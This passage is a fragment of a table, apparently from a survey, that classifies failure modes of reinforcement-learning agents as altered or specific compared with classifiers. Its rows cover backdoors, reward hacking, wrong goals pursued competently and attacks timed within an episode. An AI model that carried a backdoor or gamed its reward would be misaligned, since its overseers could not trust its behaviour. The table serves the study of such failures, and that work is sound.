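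| Wrong goal from a correct reward | Altered | A classifier can also rely on a misleading clue, but a policy can pursue the wrong goal competently over many steps |
| Backdoors | Altered | The attacker has to make the target action seem worthwhile despite its later consequences |
| Errors that compound | Specific | One wrong action changes the situations that follow |
| Attacks planned over an episode | Specific | The attacker can choose the moment and steer the agent towards a costly state |
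| Opponents that win by strange behaviour | Specific | The attacker acts inside the environment and responds to the policy |
| Gaps in self-gathered experience | Specific | The policy's own choices determine which situations it practises |
| Reward hacking | Specific | It comes from optimising a flawed score through actions, and can happen without a neural network |
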